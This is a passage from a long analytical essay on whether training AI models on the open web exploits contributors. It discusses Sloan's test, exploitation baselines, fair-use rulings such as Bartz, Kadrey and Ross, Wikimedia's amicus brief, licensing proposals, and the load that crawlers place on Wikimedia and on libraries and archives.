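Sloan begins by setting aside each side's favourite argument: the defenders' comparison of training with human learning, because no reader could answer a million people at once, and the critics' appeal to copyright law, which Sloan considers flawed. Sloan then considers the technology itself, which is built from nearly everything people have put online and leaves that material unchanged. Sloan attributes close to 90 per cent of a model's value to this material, but is willing to concede an even split with software and hardware.

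Sloan thinks the training was not okay if the models mainly produce writing and other media that crowd out human work, because the technology would then undermine the commons it came from. If the models help to cure many diseases, Sloan thinks the training was okay, even at the expense of the arts. By this standard, Sloan judged image generators "probably not okay" and general models such as Claude "probably okay". Sloan considered the question "basically settled" in AI's favour for code, because open-source programmers had expected surprising reuse for decades and the models had opened programming to new groups of people.

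In February 2025, Sloan estimated the chance of great scientific benefits at between 10 and 50 per cent, and put it no higher mostly because experiments in the physical world are slow and difficult. The new mathematics that Williams acknowledges shows that some benefits already exist, though it does not remove that obstacle.

Sloan's test is a good test of whether AI serves the public, but exploitation concerns how someone treats particular people. If a drug company tested a cure on patients without telling them, a million later recoveries would not make its treatment of those patients fair. Similarly, a change in a model's main use does not change how its developer got the data. Use does affect the fourth premise, though, because contributors are members of the public, and a cheap cure or a free coding tool is part of what they get back.

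### Better off than without AI, worse off than under fair terms

Anyone who calls the return too small has to say what they are comparing it with. Philosophers who write about exploitation call the point of comparison a baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could score how well two contributors do in three different worlds:

| | No AI | AI as it is | AI on fair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
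| **Programmer** | 100 | 110 | 115 |
| **Illustrator** | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The programmer is 10 better off than in a world without AI, but 5 worse off than under fair terms. Defenders are right about the gain and critics are right about the shortfall, so the programmer is exploited without being harmed. The illustrator is worse off than in a world without AI and worse off than under fair terms. Fair terms would make up only half of the illustrator's loss, since fair payment for old drawings need not replace lost commissions.

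But nobody can observe the last column. Wertheimer's competitive market might set a very low price, because so many web pages can substitute for one another. The economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson held that a firm exploits workers if it pays them less than their marginal product, the amount the firm would lose if one of them left. Suppose a model earns $10 billion and draws on the work of 100 million people. Leaving out any one of them might cost the firm $1, so paying $1 each, or $100 million in all, would meet that standard. But leaving out everyone would leave the firm with nothing to sell. If the text deserves half the credit, as Sloan is willing to concede, the average share is $50, or $5 billion in all. The marginal and average standards therefore differ fiftyfold in this example, even if both sides agree on every fact.

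Bargaining power explains much of the gap. A firm can do without any single website, so a contributor acting alone has little to bargain with. Most contributors had also published their work before they knew it was worth anything for training. Their weak position is the nearest equivalent to the hiker's thirst. Consent therefore matters indirectly, because people who can refuse can name a price. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) accordingly treats consent and control as prerequisites for compensation. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training, while other scholars favour levies or compulsory licences. Each proposal would change the numbers in the last column.

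The economist John Roemer offered a test for exploitation that doesn't require a fair price. In one version, a dominant group exploits a weaker one if the weaker group would do better by withdrawing and taking its own possessions, and the dominant group would do worse. AI firms would do worse if every contributor could withdraw their work. Illustrators might do better, but many programmers would lose coding tools they value, so the result may differ between contributors.

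A defender may also argue that since no firm had a duty to build a model, giving contributors a small benefit cannot be worse than giving them none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of exploitation doubt this "non-worseness claim". In its standard form, the claim covers only deals that both sides agree to and benefit from, and that do not harm outsiders. It does not cover training on the work of an unwilling illustrator who then loses commissions, because the illustrator neither agreed nor benefited.

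### A student, a search engine, a nonprofit and a firm

The four premises give different results for four users of the same open web:

| Case | Contributors made much of the value | The user gains | Contributors did not agree | The return is unfairly small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who learns from Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search engine that links to pages | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, if it sends visitors |
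| Nonprofit that trains an open-weight model | Yes | A little | Yes, for many | Probably not, for most |
| Firm that sells access to a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many | Disputed |

The student may go on to a well-paid job and never edit a page, but Wikipedia's editors offered their knowledge on those terms. A search engine is more open to objection than it looks, because it copies much of the web, sells advertising beside the results, and seldom asks site owners for explicit permission, although they can opt out. Owners have good reason to accept this as long as the engine sends them readers. If it began to answer questions without sending readers to their sites, they would have grounds for complaint even though the copying had not changed.

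The fourth premise separates the cases, because the nonprofit and the firm differ in what contributors get back. Contributors can keep and change the nonprofit's model, whereas the firm can raise the price of access to its own. Consent does not separate the two, because both may train on the same pages without asking, and an author who objects to all AI training has the same complaint against each. Profit does not separate the cases either, because the search engine also profits.

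Changing one feature of the firm at a time supports this. If the firm still asked nobody for permission but shared most of its revenue with the contributors, those who had wanted to refuse could still complain of disrespect, but it would be hard to accuse the firm of keeping an unfair share. If it instead got every contributor to sign an agreement by offering desperate writers $10 for a lifetime's work, the third premise would be false, but the exploitation would be plain.

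A company might also download the nonprofit's model, build a paid service on it and return nothing to the people whose work made the model possible. The charge of exploitation could then apply to that company, even though it had not copied any of their work itself.

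## Training on public works: copying, consent and the courts

Judges decide whether an AI company needed permission to copy people's work, not whether it took unfair advantage of them. Most of the lawsuits so far concern books, newspapers and songs rather than Wikipedia or open-source code, but they will also help to settle whether people who write for the commons can set enforceable conditions on the use of their work for training.

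### What a model keeps from its training text

Besides pointing out that text is non-rival, defenders of training argue that a model keeps patterns from its training text rather than the text itself. For most of the text, arithmetic supports this. If a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters is trained on 60 terabytes of text, the model occupies 140 gigabytes, about 0.2 per cent of the size of the text. No compression program can shrink ordinary writing that far, so the model cannot contain a copy of everything.

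The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also treats training as a form of learning, and warns that letting copyright owners restrict it would put freedom of expression at risk. Critics reply that no person learns on such a scale, which matters because of what the company can then sell. A student who learns from a textbook may write a competing one ten years later, whereas a model can produce competitors to thousands of textbooks in an afternoon. This objection concerns competition, which can hurt authors who depend on sales even if the model repeats none of their sentences.

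Models do sometimes repeat passages from their training data. The figure of 0.2 per cent is an average, and a model does not spread its capacity evenly. If a passage appears many times in the data, as a famous speech or song does, the model may memorise it word for word and produce it on request. Developers can reduce this by removing duplicates and filtering the output. Memorisation matters a good deal to someone who sells the passage, since users might get it from the chatbot instead of buying it, while the main loss for text that was already free is the author's credit.

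### Why a model's output seldom meets licence terms

People who contribute to the commons often ask for credit in a licence, which gives everyone permission in advance on certain conditions. Wikipedia publishes its text under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA). Anyone who republishes an article must credit its source, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. Anyone who publishes an adaptation, such as a translation, must also release it on the same terms. Among software licences, the MIT licence requires little more than that copies keep the author's copyright notice, while the GNU General Public License also has a share-alike rule.

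A model's output seldom meets these terms. Training mixes the influence of billions of passages into the same parameters, which hold no record of which article shaped a given sentence. The model therefore usually cannot name an author, even when it reproduces someone's wording. *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft book, criticizes this loss of attribution and share-alike. It reports that Wikimedia executives acknowledged the problem in April 2024, saying that most of their enterprise customers were "not compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules".

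The conditions bind only people who need the licence, though. Copyright protects the wording of an article and not the facts in it, so a company whose chatbot gives the date of a battle in its own words has no legal duty to credit Wikipedia. A company can also ignore the licence if the law already allows the copying. Enforcement is awkward too, because Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write, so an editor who objected would normally have to bring the case themselves.

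In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot, a coding assistant, alleging that it reproduced their open-source code without the notices their licences require. American law forbids removing copyright information from a work to help infringement. The trial judge dismissed the claim under that law because Copilot's output was not identical to the programmers' code, and they appealed. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) urged the appeals court to keep the requirement of identical copies, arguing that it holds back abusive lawsuits. The requirement also gives programmers little protection if a coding assistant reproduces their code with the variables renamed.

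A developer can avoid much of the dispute over permission by training on openly licensed text. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, described the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed writing and code that researchers assembled for training. But a model trained only on this collection would still be unable to attribute its output to the people whose work it drew on. Using such sources therefore addresses the objection of novelists who never agreed to any copying, but does much less for Wikipedia editors who agreed on condition that they be credited.

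### Fair use in the Bartz and Kadrey cases

In the United States, a company that trains a model on copyrighted works without a licence usually relies on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Purpose and market effect generally carry the most weight. A use with a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is more likely to be fair than one that replaces the original.

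The same copy can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so courts look at each use separately. After Google scanned millions of books, a federal appeals court considered the search tool, the short extracts that users could read, and the copies that libraries kept, and approved each for different reasons. In AI cases, the corresponding steps are acquiring the works, training on them, and producing output.

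In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on fair use in cases about language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so" and held that it was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic scanning printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, regardless of how the company later used some of them. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it does not show that developers owe anyone for training itself.

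Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but with obvious reluctance. He judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries by their purpose, which was training, rather than as a separate use. His larger disagreement with Alsup was over harm to the market. Chhabria thought a model could flood the market with competing books and so leave people with less reason to write, even if none of those books copied the originals. Under this theory of "market dilution", developers would generally have to pay. The writers who sued Meta lost because they had barely argued the point and had no good evidence for it.

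Of everything in these rulings, market dilution is closest to the commons' problem of losing contributors. Its opponents say it stretches copyright too far. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed by EFF and a technology industry group in support of the defendants in another case over language models, argues that copyright exists to stop infringement, not creative competition. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, replies that market harm counts, and that developers' deals with news agencies and record labels prove that a market in training licences already exists.

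### The Ross ruling and the Justice Department's statement

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions, to build a legal search tool. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the judges saw the dispute as little more than a firm copying a competitor's material to train a rival product.

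The judges also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. But lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in other cases, and Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that developers of generative AI have reason for concern. The ruling gives much stronger support to the objection to competing products than to an objection to all training. A general chatbot trained on a cookbook competes with the cookbook far less directly than one legal search service competes with another.

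The decision also has a downside for the commons. Court opinions are public, and there are a limited number of ways to state a point of law. Copyright does not protect words so close to the idea they express that protecting them would give someone control of the idea, a rule lawyers call "merger." Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. If that criticism is right, a ruling against an AI company has given a private publisher more control over descriptions of public law, which is the kind of expansion that worried Boyle.

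Four weeks before the Ross ruling, the federal government intervened on the developers' side in the largest American case. *In re OpenAI* combines lawsuits by authors and news organisations, including The New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the US Department of Justice urged Stein to treat training as fair use. It argued that training reveals nothing to the public and therefore cannot replace the original work, and that judges should consider any infringing output separately. To ridicule Chhabria's theory of market dilution, it noted that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Under that theory, it said, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published.

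The law professor Sag agrees with most of this but thinks the government separates training from output too sharply. Sag imagines a model that is trained only on the Harry Potter novels and reliably produces stories that closely copy J. K. Rowling's characters and plots. In that case, Sag argues, it would be artificial to ignore the stories when judging the copying that made them possible. Sag does not think this helps The New York Times much, because a few articles extracted from a model under abnormal conditions are weak evidence about its ordinary use.

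The government's lawyers do not follow their own rule either. They exclude the harm that later output might do to publishers, but they count the public benefits of training, such as help for writers and scientific breakthroughs, which also reach the public through output. A judge who counts only the benefits will rule for the developer almost regardless of the facts. A consistent judge would either leave out both and consider only the copying, or include both, as Chhabria tried to do.

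### The Wikimedia Foundation's brief

Stein also received 52 briefs from outsiders by the deadline at the end of October, according to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026). Of these, 26 supported the authors and publishers, 18 supported the defendants and eight were neutral. One of the neutral briefs came from the Wikimedia Foundation, whose volunteers wrote much of the best text that developers train on. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation filed it on 29 October 2026 and gave a different answer for each step.

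On training, Wikimedia sided with OpenAI and Microsoft and argued that the copying was probably fair use. Volunteers use language models to find vandalism, copyright violations and articles that need work, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026), and the foundation took this position partly because it fears that a ban on unlicensed training would hold back such tools.

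Wikipedia could also suffer from a broad victory for the publishers. In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims that ChatGPT's output infringed their rights. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, law professor Sag read the order as suggesting that short summaries of popular novels are very likely to infringe unless they qualify as fair use. Wikipedia has thousands of such summaries, all written by people.

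Wikimedia sided with the publishers on retrieval. It argued that reproducing passages from fetched pages in answers was probably not fair use, and that companies should follow each page's licence and credit its authors. It complained that ChatGPT reproduces Creative Commons text without necessarily giving credit or sharing the result on the same terms. Wikimedia was also worried about newspapers, because Wikipedia's editors depend on published sources. In a blog post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, it warned that blanket fair use "could lead to a more closed web".

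Treating the two steps differently makes good practical sense. A retrieval system has just opened the page, so it has the address, can usually find the licence and can easily credit the source. A trained model has no such record. An answer from retrieval may also be more likely to replace a visit to the page, though showing this would need evidence about readers' behaviour. The weakness in Wikimedia's position is that a licence governs copied wording. If a chatbot takes three facts from an article and puts them in new sentences, its answer may reproduce nothing that the licence covers, and the foundation would have to base its case on the temporary copy that the system made along the way.

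Wikimedia's third argument was that scraping a page, or copying it automatically from a website, should not count as a "use" in copyright law. The publishers want Stein to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles, whatever it did with them afterwards. If Stein agreed, a researcher who downloads pages to study them, or an archive that saves them, might have to justify the download as well as the study or the archive. Wikimedia thinks the court should look at what the copy is for. Even if scraping is not a "use", it can still burden a server, and Wikimedia's argument does not excuse that load.

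That view is harder to reconcile with *Bartz*, where Alsup held Anthropic responsible for keeping pirated books, separately from any use of them in training. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that getting material from "unsavory sources" is not a distinct use but may be relevant to market harm. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly taking pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. A judge could accept much of Wikimedia's argument and still condemn piracy by distinguishing pages that their owners put on the open web, which make up most of the knowledge commons, from stolen books.

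EFF and the Copyright Alliance took more predictable sides. EFF supported OpenAI and Microsoft, while the Copyright Alliance backed the authors and publishers and denied that training is transformative at all. Wikimedia therefore agrees with EFF on training but is closer to the Copyright Alliance on retrieval. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November. Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November.

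### Rulings and an opinion from Europe

Two European trial courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because its parameters did not store them. Getty could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, and had already dropped its complaint about it. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that keeping lyrics in the parameters was copying that needed a licence. Both courts could be right about their own facts, since a model may retain a famous lyric but no recognisable trace of an ordinary photograph.

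The European Union's highest court has not yet decided a case on generative AI, but one of its advisers, Szpunar, has given an opinion on the first to reach it. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. Szpunar added that training generally falls within the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The exception lets copyright owners opt out. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that it also requires lawful access, which rules out pirate sites.

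Szpunar was stricter about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, says judges should check whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall. They should also check whether its answer only relates facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible steps to prevent it. The opinion does not bind the court, and the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending there.

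| | Acquiring the works | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Pirated library unlawful; buying and scanning fair | Fair | Not in dispute |
| *Kadrey* | Judged by its purpose | Fair on the evidence, but often not | May count as market harm |
| US Department of Justice | No position | Fair | Judge case by case |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Scraping is not a "use" | Probably fair | Retrieval probably not fair |
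| Szpunar | Must be lawful | Generally allowed, with an opt-out | Retrieval may infringe if it reuses wording |

Nobody in the table thinks that training is always unlawful, though the Copyright Alliance, which is not included, takes a much less favorable view of training. Szpunar and Wikimedia worked from different laws but put the boundary between training and retrieval in much the same place.

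### Who could afford a licence

If training required permission, developers would have to negotiate with owners, or legislators could create a compulsory licence. Under a compulsory licence, anyone who pays a set fee may use a work, and the owner cannot refuse. The main argument for either scheme is that creators would get paid. The Association of American Publishers and its allies told Stein, in a brief that Albanese quotes, that fair use should not excuse uncompensated copying where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The Copyright Alliance points to OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and to Amazon's with The New York Times.

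Sag doubts that such deals could ever cover more than a tiny fraction of the data needed to train a leading model. Collecting societies such as ASCAP, which licenses music in the United States, can manage millions of rights, but a model's training text involves billions. Owners of concentrated and valuable material, such as a newspaper archive or a large discussion forum, can sell access to it, but someone who wrote an obscure blog post is unlikely to be offered a deal.

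EFF's main objection is that only the largest firms could afford licensing fees, so a rule meant to restrain them would protect them from competition. The Justice Department's lawyers make the same argument and add that much of the money would go to old media companies because they have published so much. The lawyers take no position on whether a licensing system could work. The White House has also suggested that Congress consider making collective licensing possible, without addressing when developers would need a licence.

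EFF's objection is strong against fixed fees and against thousands of separate negotiations, in which only a big company can pay the lawyers, but much weaker against a fee set as a share of revenue. Suppose the law charged every developer $500 million a year. A firm with revenue of $50 billion would pay 1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million could not pay at all. If the law instead took 2 per cent of revenue, the large firm would pay $1 billion and the start-up $400,000. A nonprofit that gave away an open-weight model and earned nothing from it would pay nothing.

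Sharing revenue raises a different problem, which is deciding whom to pay. If the $1 billion were split equally among 100 million contributors, each would get $10. If it were divided by how much text each owner had published, large publishers would take most of it, as the government's lawyers predict. A Wikipedia article may have hundreds of editors, many of them pseudonymous, who never asked for money. The commons would probably gain more if the money went to hosting and maintenance, as it would under the levy that Khattar and Kostakis propose. But that would leave out the novelists, who object to the use of their own work.

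Free training does not guarantee competition either. A start-up that pays nothing for text still has to buy or rent enormous numbers of chips, and the biggest firms can already outbid it for exclusive access to paywalled archives. Licence fees would make it even harder to enter the market. A legislator concerned mainly with market concentration would do well to exempt small developers and open-weight models from any fee.

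### Creative Commons and reciprocity

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that wrote Wikipedia's licence, has argued since 2023 that AI training should generally count as fair use. It also says that its licences apply only where the law requires permission. The conditions on credit and share-alike could therefore apply if a court decided that training required permission, but otherwise a developer may ignore them. Adding a "no AI" clause to text already in circulation would not solve this, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable.

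Creative Commons still thinks that developers owe something in return. In June 2025 it proposed "CC signals", a set of standard, machine-readable requests that the holder of a large collection could attach to it. The holder might ask for credit, for money or other support in proportion to the benefit, for a contribution to the wider community, or for the resulting AI system to be open. The underlying idea, which Creative Commons calls reciprocity, is that people who take from the commons should help to keep it going.

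These signals would not extend copyright, so they avoid the risk of restricting material in order to protect it. But they are only requests. A company that ignored them would usually break no law, and the companies most likely to honour them already give something back. The signals would work better if a collection's host could reserve fast, reliable access for companies that agreed to them, since refusing would then mean losing that access.

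### What a ruling leaves open

A ruling on training determines who can stop the copying or charge for it, and so who has bargaining power. It does little to settle whether training harms the commons. The seven million pirated books in *Bartz* were mostly private property, and Anthropic's conduct could be unlawful even if Wikipedia lost no readers or editors. Copying can also be lawful but unfair, for the same reasons a sale to a desperate buyer can be.

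Lawful conduct can also damage the commons. Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot may lawfully open a page and pass on the facts in its own words, however many visits the page loses. Szpunar warns in his introduction that intellectual property law can deal with only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

American law also has a gap. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues that judges should count what society loses if fair use weakens sources such as Wikipedia, alongside the benefits of the technology. But the fourth fair use factor concerns a work's market or value, and Wikipedia gives its articles away. An encyclopedia that lost a tenth of its editors would have no lost sales to show a court, as a novelist might. Finding out whether AI was responsible would mean studying the encyclopedia's traffic, its server bills and the people who stopped editing.

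## Crawler traffic and the closing of open websites

Wikipedia's server load is easier to study than its loss of editors because engineers can measure load directly. The number of pages a crawler downloads can greatly understate the load it puts on the host's servers, according to figures from the Wikimedia Foundation.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Wikimedia runs two main data centres and five caching centres, according to Petrillo and Müller in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. The caching centres keep copies of pages that people nearby have opened recently. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that when someone opens an article, the nearest centre sends its copy, if it has one, at little cost. Otherwise, the request goes to a main data centre, which sends the page back, and the nearest centre keeps a copy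 for the next reader.

People tend to read the same pages, while a crawler goes through the whole site, including pages that nobody has opened for months. Suppose 1,000 readers open the same ten articles, a crawler opens 1,000 different ones, and no nearby server has copies of any of them yet. The main data centre handles 1,000 requests from the crawler but only ten from the readers, because the nearby server saves a copy of each article the first time someone opens it.

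In 2025, bots accounted for about 35 per cent of Wikimedia's page views and at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. If the two percentages cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view produced about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. These figures cover all bots, including those of search engines. Copyhype, citing a New York Times report of July 2026, attributes nearly a third of the most bandwidth-intensive traffic to bots associated with AI training. This lower figure doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because it covers fewer kinds of bots.

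The bandwidth that people and bots used to download pictures and videos from Wikimedia grew by 50 per cent between January 2024 and April 2025. Mueller and her co-authors attribute most of the growth to programs collecting images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed files.

When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and some users had to wait for pages to load. Human viewers caused the surge, but crawlers contributed to the congestion by using up spare capacity that might have absorbed the extra traffic.

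In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced limits on its APIs, the channels through which programs request data, because automated traffic was still putting an unsustainable load on its servers, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits*. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) explains that the foundation aims to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers. Some scraping seems to be duplicated by accident. Petrillo and Müller report that several teams at one big company may each collect the same data without the company realising how much traffic it generates.

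### What libraries, museums and repositories report

Unlike Wikimedia, many smaller hosts have no engineers on call. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which helps galleries, libraries, archives and museums put their collections online, surveyed such institutions about bots. Weinberg reports in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that 39 of the 43 that replied had seen a recent rise in traffic. Of those 39, 27 blamed bots gathering AI training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. Many had not been tracking bots and noticed the increase only when their collections went offline.

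The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), whose members host research that anyone may read, surveyed its members in the same month. The survey, reported in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025), received 66 responses, two-thirds of them from Europe, Canada and the United States. Copyhype reports that more than 90 per cent of the repositories had encountered AI bots and that roughly two-thirds of those, or about 40 repositories, had suffered service disruptions.

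Neither survey can show how common the problem is among all institutions. Weinberg admits that people with bot trouble were more likely to reply, and the same may be true of COAR's members. It is also hard to tell who runs the bots. Weinberg cites a report of one harvester that used over 200 internet addresses at once, and of others that gave a different name with every request. The outages are therefore better established than their cause. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory also describes traffic that benefits nobody, from bots stuck in endless loops requesting thousands of links that lead nowhere.

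Institutions also differ greatly in their resources. Weinberg found that some large ones can serve almost any amount of data without worrying about the cost, while some small ones run on systems that were already crashing.

### How websites keep crawlers out

The mildest defence is robots.txt, a small file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies AI training data, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within a year, sites had used robots.txt to bar AI crawlers from about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and about 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

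*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a TollBit report that found that 30 per cent of scrapes in late 2025 broke explicit robots.txt instructions. TollBit has an interest in this finding because it sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, but museums and libraries similarly told Weinberg that robots.txt did not stop bots from overwhelming them.

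Many of them have turned to firewalls, which reject visitors by internet address, country or the name their software gives. These work better but often block the wrong visitors. COAR (2025) warned that repositories that blocked machines were also blocking the indexes, directories and scholarly aggregators that help people find their papers. Most of Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to go further and require a login, partly because it would put off welcome visitors and partly because they had put their collections online to make them easy to see.

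More than 340 American news sites now block the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps public copies of web pages, according to Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*. The publishers fear that AI firms will take their articles from the archive for free, but none has produced evidence that a firm has done so. The New York Times began blocking one of the archive's bots in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the reason for every block. A senior researcher at the Times uses the archive's Wayback Machine every day to find documents that the newspaper no longer keeps, according to Mark Graham, who runs the service.

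The remaining defence is to sell access. Some publishers and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, want AI companies to pay to crawl. Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity* criticises this as a way to "re-engineer scarcity at the point of access". Some AI companies have also signed exclusive contracts for data that used to be more widely available. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call these contracts "extractive enclosure" and the publishers' restrictions "defensive enclosure". An exclusive contract fits the strict meaning of enclosure well because it gives one company the power to keep others out. Macpherson and Tumadóttir also use "extractive enclosure" for treating public text as free raw material, which by itself shuts nobody out.

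### Molly White's case against walls

White thinks most of these defences are a mistake for people who wanted to share. White's *Wait, not like that* describes a Wikipedia editor whose article is sold as an e-book, and a photographer whose freely licensed picture is used in a cryptocurrency scheme. Many contributors feel the same way about AI training, and they naturally try to regain control.

White argues that stricter licences would not help. Nobody can write a licence that forbids every unwelcome use while keeping the benefits of open access. If each reuser had to ask permission, only people with time, money and bargaining power would get it. AI firms have trained on fully copyrighted works anyway.

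Barriers that block some bots also keep people out. A paywall excludes readers who cannot pay, a registration form requires personal details, and a CAPTCHA can shut out disabled people. Any of these may also keep a page out of search results. Contributors who wanted everyone to have their work end up withholding it from the public to spite a company that may already have a copy. White asks whether it matters that a child who learns from ChatGPT how carbon dioxide traps heat never opened Wikipedia.

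This argument is persuasive when the author's aim was to spread knowledge, but much less so for a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. It also needs qualifying for a museum whose server keeps failing, because a login turns away some readers while a crash turns away all of them. White recognises that crawlers can drain a project's resources, and hopes to use contracts and collective bargaining to get AI firms to credit their sources and pay for the load. But if training is fair use, a host's bargaining power comes largely from its ability to slow or block a firm's crawlers. White's remedy therefore also needs a barrier, though one that only heavy users would encounter.

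### Who is responsible when a site closes

A fair way to divide the blame is to ask whether the site would have closed even if crawlers had put little load on its servers. A repository that adds a login after three outages would probably have stayed open if the bots had downloaded its papers slowly or taken one bulk copy. The crawlers' operators are then mainly responsible, even though the repository's staff added the login. A newspaper that objects to AI training would have blocked the crawlers regardless of load. The newspaper is responsible for that choice, and whether it was reasonable depends on the objection to training rather than on server costs.

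In *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, Werdmuller (2026) calls blocking "completely rational" for publishers, who fear losing direct contact with their readers and the income it brings. Blocking can be rational for each publisher and still leave the public worse off. Blocking the Internet Archive is harder to excuse, because historians and reporters certainly lose something and publishers have not shown that it protects them.

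Hosts can contribute to the problem as well. Many programmers point out that Wikipedia offers bulk downloads, and one of them, Simon Willison, wrote in April 2025 that there is "no excuse for crawling Wikipedia". Bulk downloads are available for the text, but HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who commented on Mueller's article, noted that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of Commons media for over a decade, and media was where bandwidth use had grown. Mueller agreed that bulk files might help researchers and developers, but doubted that they would satisfy the AI industry. Companies want one tool that works on every site, and some were scraping material that Wikimedia already offered in bulk. Wikimedia could have made good behaviour easier, but that does not excuse companies that scraped what they could have downloaded in bulk.

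### Remedies for the load itself

These problems can be solved without stopping training, because the load comes from downloading pages. Banning training would not end the load, since AI systems also fetch pages while they work. In October 2026 Wikimedia reported that OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had crawled millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

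Rate limits, which cap how much one user can request in a given time, deal with the load directly. They can also hinder volunteers, whose tools make many requests. One contributor on Wikimedia's technical mailing list, Wikitech-l, worried that people who had to ask for an exemption would give up on the task. Someone replied that logged-in users get generous limits and that some tools are exempt.

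A strict download limit can also weaken a safeguard against enclosure. Wikimedia has long promised a "right to fork": anyone may copy a whole project and run it elsewhere if they lose faith in the foundation. In April 2025 its policy asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying all 144 million files on Commons would take nearly three years if they averaged two megabytes each. Bulk downloads would protect this right much better, but someone has to pay to prepare and host them.

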